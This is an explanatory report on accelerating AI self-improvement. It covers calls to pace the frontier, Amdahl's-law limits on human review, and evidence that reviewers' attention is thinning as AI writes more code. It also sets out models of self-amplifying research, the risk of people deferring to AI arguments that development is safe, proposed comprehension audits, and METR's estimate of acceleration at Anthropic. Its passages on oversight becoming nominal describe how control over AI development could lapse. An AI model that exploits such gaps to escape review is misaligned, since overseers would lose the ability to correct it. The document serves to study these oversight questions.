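Many people who work on frontier AI share at least some of these fears. On 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, employees of several companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that capability development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand ...". It adds that society may therefore need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international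 effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. An early tally found that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though the tally's staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

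The hazard described in the statement is acceleration beyond human understanding or control, which could happen in case 2 as well as in case 3. The statement does not distinguish improvement that people have approved from improvement that they have not. It contains no request to slow down now, no maximum speed, and no conditions for slowing later.

Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, says most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. On that reading, the signatories object only to extreme speed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thinks the statement is much too mild. He welcomes the admission that society might need more time, but doubts security measures would achieve anything once recursive self-improvement is seriously under way.

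The statement shows that many insiders take the danger of speed seriously. But most of their colleagues did not sign it, and thezvi, who supports it, thinks it was kept vague deliberately so that people who disagree about the risks could all sign. Some of those involved have since gone further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a September essay in which Pachocki says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

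### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits, and people might die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. Fast progress improves defences too, since a model that finds a software flaw can help fix it. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls a global pause a bad idea that "empowers doomsayers".

One reply is that much of the delay in medicine happens outside AI laboratories. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark says that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve, making discovery five times as fast cuts the total from ten years to 8.4. The reply is weaker for benefits that need no trials, such as better software, which a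 slowdown would delay in full.

Harmful uses of AI need not face the same delays as beneficial ones. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but someone who wants to release a virus or break into a power company's computers needs nobody's permission. Very fast progress may therefore bring some harms well before it brings cures. A slowdown could also leave useful work alone. Fist and Khan would move people and chips from the riskiest kinds of automated AI research to applied tools, defences and safety work. They think this could spread the benefits of AI more widely than if companies concentrated on automating their own research.

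A harder problem is that slowing down may help the least careful developers. Anthropic accepts that everyone could be less safe if such developers caught up, and Goldstein doubts that China would join a pause. This is a strong argument against one company or country slowing down alone for long, which is why *Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort. It does little to weaken the speed view, which already includes the danger of a careless developer racing ahead.

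A slowdown might also start before everyone agrees to it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since the American models available to them would be less capable. A developer can benefit from a competitor's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the other's outputs. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that if the work is dangerous enough, stopping is a company's best choice whatever its rivals do, and makes it easier for those rivals to stop. In August 2026, thezvi was not convinced that the danger had reached that point, but was less confident than two weeks earlier.

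Speed does no harm unless the system being improved is dangerous, as critics can point out. Nobody would mind if chess programs made five years of progress in one, so a rule against speed would need some way to exempt harmless systems. But people often have to study a model for some time to learn whether it is dangerous. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the statement as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Even a model that is safe in its owner's hands could give that owner too much power.

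Progress may also never become fast enough for any of this to matter. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, found that some observers expect rapid acceleration while others see a mundane extension of existing tools. A shortage of chips or diminishing returns to research could keep capabilities growing at about their current rate. The dangers of speed would then be roughly those the world already faces, and the autonomy view would better describe what is new.

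## Can people still direct improvement that is very fast?

Cases 2 and 3 both bring five years of progress in one year, and differ only in whether people approved it. In practice, though, a company can't add approval to a programme without slowing it, because people need time to read, test and think.

### Human review as a speed limit

Amdahl's law, which explains why faster drug discovery does less than one might hope to speed up medicine, applies to AI development too. Suppose people spend a share h of each generation on review, and AI does everything else k times as fast as before. The whole generation then becomes faster by a factor of

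S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However large k becomes, S can never exceed 1/h.

Suppose a generation takes 12 months, and people spend 2 of them reviewing the new model and the research behind it. If AI does the other ten months' work ten times as fast, that work takes one month and the generation takes three, a fourfold speedup. Even if AI did that work instantly, the generation would still take two months for review, so the speedup can't exceed sixfold. For a tenfold speedup, the generation would have to take 1.2 months. With one month spent on the other work, the review would have to shrink from two months to about six days.

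| Time people spend on review | Length of a generation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 months | 6 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.5 months | 8 times |
| 6 days | 1.2 months | 10 times |
| None | 1 month | 12 times |

The company will be more tempted to cut the review as everything else gets faster. Before AI sped anything up, halving the two-month review would have shortened the generation from 12 months to 11. Once the other work takes only a month, halving the review shortens the generation from three months to two, which saves as much time as making all the other work instantaneous.

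So approval limits the speed of improvement if it takes as long as before. Case 2 could still reach its fivefold speed with a full two-month review, but only if AI did everything else 25 times as fast. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) similarly groups evaluation gates, where development waits for a test, with limits on electrical power as ways to keep capability growth within bounds. If approval instead speeds up with the research, reviewers have six days for what used to take two months. Unless they have become ten times as efficient, they can give only nominal approval, meaning approval by people who cannot in practice assess what they approve.

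Real research is less orderly than the formula assumes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted hardware design, warns that the length of a project depends on which tasks have to wait for others and on when people are available. An AI company could start each generation before it had finished reviewing the last. With enough reviewers, the company in the example could produce a new model every month even if each review still took two months. But each model would then be built by a predecessor that nobody had finished checking, and by the time a review found a fault, two newer models would exist.

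A company could also make more progress in each generation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, which describes using extra capacity to do more work in the same time. If the company kept its generations at three months, its agents could run many more experiments in each. Capability might rise faster without shortening the review, but the reviewers would have far more to read in the same two months.

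The ceiling is also higher if plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity can reach at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people could achieve alone, where σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If α is five-sixths, the ceiling is sixfold when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, and 36-fold when σ is 0.5. This flexibility would be useful for most research tasks, but for approval it would mean less human review of each piece of research, which can make approval nominal.

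### Approval without attention

Companies are already running into this limit. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code with AI. An automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the company's codebase. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, since very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic does not say that people have stopped reviewing code. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks.

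Some people at OpenAI describe a larger change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes a pseudonymous colleague, roon, who says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval is meaningless without comprehension, and that a company can truly comply with the Beijing red line only if its people understand what the AI has written.

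They also looked for signs of declining attention in more than 2,000 public software projects run by AI developers and by larger organisations with AI work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed held steady at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use. Checking only whether a person had reviewed each change would have missed most of this decline. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, the share of changes that a person reviewed also fell, to below 30%.

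Fewer comments may partly reflect better code, and open-source projects work differently from AI companies. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, which could likewise mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes, that staff are watching less closely, or both.

Reviewers who are short of time may become too lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that patent examiners who have fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and weaker ones. Naito reasons that reviewers can properly check everything only while their workload, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, is no more than the time they have. If that workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter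 of 2026 as in 2024. If the work of reviewing grew that fast, doubling capacity would postpone the overload by about eight months.

Naito's analysis concerns fields such as patents and peer review, where anyone can submit work and reviewers cannot control how much arrives. An AI company can limit the amount of work to review by running fewer agents. That would keep approval meaningful but also slow the research.

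Reviewers also cannot easily tell which items are safe to skim. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a short AI-written answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to check. The time needed depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how much the reviewer knows and what is at stake. Frontier AI research tends to be new and consequential, so allotting a fixed number of minutes to each change would be a poor way to divide reviewers' time.

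Checking is also easy to put off. In the exercise described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), teams working to a deadline struggled to read and discuss everything their AI assistants produced. Two teams admitted trying to "plow ahead instead of ensuring the quality of the work". The exercise was small and the stakes were low, but an AI company racing its competitors is also under time pressure, and it has stronger reasons to keep going without checking.

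### A nearly closed loop with people in it

Having people in the process does not settle whether improvement feeds on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI development as a loop that can include researchers, computers and testing procedures as well as the AI. Four quantities determine how the loop behaves:

- Gain is how much an improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way.
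- Closure is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment.
- Frontier hardness is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult as AI gets better.
- Delay is the time between an improvement and its return as faster research.

The reproduction number, R, is gain times closure divided by hardness, and is much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effect of each small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, although ordinary research can still make progress even then. With a gain of 3, a hardness of 2 and a closure of 0.5, meaning that half of the potential gets through, R is 0.75. If closure rises to 0.8, R rises to 1.2.

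Closure is different from autonomy. It can be high even when people still do a substantial part of the work, provided they evaluate and merge the AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous system whose work keeps failing its tests. So the approved programme in case 2 could be just as self-amplifying as the unapproved one in case 3, and a well-organised approval process would make that more likely.

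In this model, reviewers can reduce closure by rejecting work, and they can stop the self-amplification if they reject enough. With a gain of 3 and a hardness of 2, they would have to keep more than a third of the potential gain out of the next model. They can also increase the delay by taking longer. This limits the pace but cannot bring R below 1, so a long review that always ends in approval slows the self-amplification without stopping it. However many chips and agents the company adds, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R during each delay. If R is 2, the effect can double at most every two months when the delay is two months, and at most every six days if the company cuts the delay to six days.

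People might not notice when R passes 1. Burtsev shows that a loop just above that point can look like ordinary acceleration, while a company with R below 1 can progress very quickly by buying more chips. Managers who watched only the speed of progress could approve the step that made improvement self-amplifying without realising it. They could also miss it by looking only at their own company, because R can exceed 1 for a group of companies that share tools and ideas while staying below 1 inside each of them.

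Nobody has yet measured gain, closure or hardness well enough to say where the industry stands. Burtsev chose illustrative values, with gain ranging from 0.5 to 15. The resulting time between broadly competent AI and superintelligence ranges from about 53 years to less than six months. In the 53-year scenario, R never reaches 1, but AI's help with research brings superintelligence about 22 years sooner. In the scenarios where R rises above 1, research eventually becomes so hard that the self-amplification stops, though a major new idea could restart it. The model helps separate speed, autonomy and self-amplification, but it cannot forecast any of them.

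### Deferring to the AI

Even reviewers with plenty of time may be unable to judge what they see. Vincent Conitzer, an academic AI researcher who joined a working group on when recursive self-improvement should go ahead, considers a process in which AI does all the work and people only approve its proposed steps. Those people may eventually struggle to understand what is going on, but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

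Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares people directing AI self-improvement to a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail, and asks whether the judge would ever go against an opaque AI system that labels the person "high-risk". Conitzer thinks experienced judges already tend to defer to fairly simple systems on a familiar kind of question, so people would find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI making a case about an even more capable one.

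The comparison with judges is suggestive, but Conitzer cites no study of how often judges defer. A judge who releases someone labelled "high-risk" may also be blamed if that person later commits a crime, so following the label can be the cautious choice. In an AI company, following advice to continue is usually the less cautious choice. The manager also has an incentive to approve, because refusing delays the company, while the harm from approving may appear much later or somewhere else.

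People don't inevitably defer to automated advice. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked such advice more carefully and relied on it less. This supports requiring a named person to approve each step. But accountability helps only if that person can check the advice, and Conitzer's main worry is that eventually nobody will be able to.

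If AI came to reason in ways that people could not follow at all, slowing it down would not make their approval meaningful. Conitzer imagines asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog has useful views about dinner and walks, but giving it another year to think about the move would not help.

Before that point, speed matters a lot, because the safety research that helps people judge a model takes calendar time. Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and doubts that researchers clearly foresaw them. If new models arrive faster than people can study such failures, human approval becomes a formality. Fast improvement can therefore leave people unable to direct it, which is the danger that concerns proponents of the autonomy view, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

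### Could AI make the reviewers faster?

One reply is that AI can also speed up review. If AI tools made reviewers ten times as efficient, the two-month review in the example would take six days with no loss of quality. The company would get its tenfold gain, and the approval would still be based on real review.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to take seriously the possibility that people can still direct very fast improvement. Automation could narrow the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, by freeing researchers from routine work to spend more time checking. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. The paper also compares AI to high-level programming languages. Programmers who use them do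 not write the low-level instructions that the computer carries out, yet their software mostly does what they intended, because the compilers that translate their code rarely make mistakes.

Experimental evidence suggests that AI can help reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, in which reviewers received feedback from a language model. The feedback improved their reviews in 89% of cases and did not affect the share of papers accepted. But this improvement does not mean that people could review papers in a tenth of the time, and people still did the reviewing in the study.

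The reply works only if the AI catches the faults that a careful person would have caught. The AI's checking is easiest to trust when a mechanical test exists, such as whether a rewritten program gives the same results in less time. Much AI research includes work of this kind, which people could safely approve quickly. But no such test can establish that a new model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. Claude also reviews code that Claude wrote, and Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. If the writer and the checker share a blind spot, running the checker more often will not reveal it.

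Naito argues that people must test the checker, because someone who relies on an untested one is approving work that nobody has really reviewed. Programmers can trust a compiler partly because they use the same one for years. An AI company that produces a new model every 1.2 months could keep using an old checker that its staff understood well, but the models under review would soon be more capable than the checker. If the company upgraded the checker with every generation, people would have to test each new version, which would take up some of the time the checker was supposed to save.

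The reviewers also need to see more than a polished account of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that well-presented AI-written papers can hide failures that are visible only in the code and the record of how the agents worked. A tool that condensed a month of research into two pages would save reviewers a lot of time, but it might leave out what they needed to know. Examining the whole record is safer, but reviewers would have to check much more material, mostly with the help of AI.

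People also have to keep their skills. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do the work themselves could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Companies might also employ fewer researchers.

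Finally, the company has to put the time it saves into checking. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could instead use that time to make AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. If the amount of research keeps growing, a single improvement in reviewers' tools would not be enough for long. Review would have to keep speeding up at the same rate, which is possible only if AI does more and more of it.

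People would presumably still do some of the review. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the original two-month review ten times as fast, and people still need six days for the rest. The review then takes a little over 11 days, and a generation is nearly nine times as fast as at the start, instead of four times. So the reply could be largely right about speed. But the approval means something only if six days of human judgement, applied to what the AI selected for people to see, are enough to find a reason to refuse. If people handed over the last tenth too, they would have to rely on having built the AI reviewer correctly. Conitzer similarly argues that if alignment research were fully automated, building the AI that takes it over would be the last alignment work people did.

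Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research they direct with AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at short notice and question the people responsible, typically for up to ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to produce the answers. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until someone could. If a quarter of a company's projects had this problem, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

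A team that used AI tools well should be able to pass the audits, so a company would not fail simply for working quickly. No one has yet tried the audits at a frontier company, and they cover only some of what a person approving a new model needs to know. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because researchers do not understand neural networks well enough. A team could therefore understand all of its code and experiments and still not know whether its model would build a safe successor.

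## How fast is AI research speeding up, and who is directing it?

How much time reviewers have depends on how fast AI research is accelerating. Most published figures come from Anthropic, and most measure how much work its staff get done. This differs from the speed of research, because a company can write far more code or run many more experiments without its models improving any faster.

### Eight times as much code

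Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its tracking system misses some of Claude's code and because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

The amount of code each engineer merged stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times its 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. (The same article elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, although output began to rise in 2025.) Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

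Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic is unlikely to have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes did not bring AI research four years forward. The amount of code is growing outside AI companies too. GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store their work, recorded about a billion changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, but this does not mean that software is improving fourteen times as fast.

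Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as a line written before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the eightfold rise amounts to a fourfold one. Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

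### What researchers think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

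METR has compared such impressions with measurements. In a trial with open-source programmers, METR (2026) found that those who had also taken part in an earlier round finished their tasks in about 18% less time with AI. For new recruits, the saving was about 4%. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving. METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger for people and tasks not included in the trial. Some programmers reported very large gains, but METR had already found such reports quite unreliable.

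METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate the value gained from AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long their tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. If a plain chart would have been enough, the dashboard is worth much less to the researcher than the days of work it would have required.

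Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models. This figure and the fourfold one from March are probably both too high. But if people exaggerated about as much both times, AI's help to researchers grew a great deal in between.

### Who makes the research decisions

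Claude is already far better than people at some narrow research tasks. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training is unlikely to speed up this much. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

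The agents in Anthropic's April experiment had more freedom. They looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But the agents could score each attempt at this problem.

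Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave each model the session up to that moment and had it propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

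The test favours the models because it used only moments when the researcher could have done better. Anthropic repeated it with 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This also suggests that the judge did not simply prefer whatever an AI had proposed.

If the best model won 64% of the time after weak human choices and 20% after strong ones, and half of all human choices were weak, it would win 42% of the time overall. It would win more than half the time only if more than about 68% of human choices were weak, which seems unlikely for experienced researchers. Even a model that always picked the best next step would not necessarily pick the right projects to start. Anthropic thinks people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

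### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public estimate of how fast the models themselves are improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

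METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Progress that used to take Anthropic a year would take six months at twice the earlier pace, about nine months at 1.3 times, and four months at 3 times.

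Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

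The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged trend. That is hard to believe given the newer internal models, which stay on the steeper trend line.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, among other parts.

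Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers catch up. METR was free to state its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

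METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague with no such tie checked that person's work. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers have an outside opinion on Anthropic's pace, but they mostly cannot check it themselves.

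Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called this more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

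Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers can do. Cotra's simple model assumes that better algorithms and more computing power each used to supply half of that progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments also grows as before, researchers have to do about nine times as much work to make discoveries three times as fast. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passes outside.

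Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. But if the estimate is roughly right, people at Anthropic are directing about ten times as much work per day as they could without AI, which leaves them far less time to think about each part.

Human researchers are still directing the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed without AI taking over the most important decisions.

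### Google DeepMind's steady line

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress and a steady rise in the company's internal capability index, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its new model, Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

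AI writes nearly as large a share of Google's code as of Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later to 75%, with human developers reviewing the AI's code. AI also helped Google finish one complicated code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier. If Google DeepMind's progress stayed at the same pace despite this much automation, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast research is moving.

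A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different line. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself, and that he said people would continue to oversee it.

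The two accounts may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu was using the term in its loose sense. AI could be contributing a lot and still only be keeping the index on its earlier trend, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster release schedule. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but these offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and were not successive generations.

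The pace may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the company's products. It is hard to tell because Google DeepMind has not published an outside assessment like METR's. If Google DeepMind's October findings are right, the acceleration at Anthropic has not yet spread to every leading company. That would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which included other developers' models.

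### What could keep progress slow

One good reason to doubt that research will keep accelerating is that ideas need testing on chips, which agents cannot produce by thinking harder. In Cotra's model, making researchers a hundred times as productive would speed up discovery only tenfold if computing power for experiments did not also grow faster. The gain would be smaller still if extra thought were a poor substitute for experiments. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue, and the company accepts that chip factories, electricity grids or the connections between chips could limit the pace of research.

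Another possible limit is what models can learn from the available data. Developers can easily train and test models on tasks with clear answers, and much of METR's evidence comes from such tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, warns that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Anthropic admits that more data and computing power may not give models the judgement of a great researcher, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. But it argues that such ideas have always been years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at.

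The recent jump might also be temporary. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have improved so much because it was unusually large, and that later models could return to a slower pace. Anthropic might also tune its models to the benchmarks in its own index. METR's findings count against the size explanation more than the tuning one, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and the newer internal models have kept up the pace. METR says recent progress is harder to measure because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right.

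Industry-wide growth can also speed up even if each company grows at a steady rate, because the fastest-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Capability trends could steepen for the same reason if the fastest company supplies more of the leading models. This effect can't explain METR's main estimate, which compares Anthropic with its own past.

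AI companies and their investors also profit if people believe self-improvement is near. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The technology analyst Michael Spencer said start-ups working on self-improvement had been raising huge sums. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out.

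This is a good reason to discount the company's surveys and its choice of examples. It applies less to the August risk report, in which Anthropic's public wording was more cautious than its private estimate. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have done the opposite, although a company that wanted to avoid triggering its own safety threshold might have chosen the cautious wording.

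Some experts who expected slow progress have changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most direct reply to the sceptics, but they can't check it because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

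### Forecasts of full automation

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

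They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, adjusted to match the present 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
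| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

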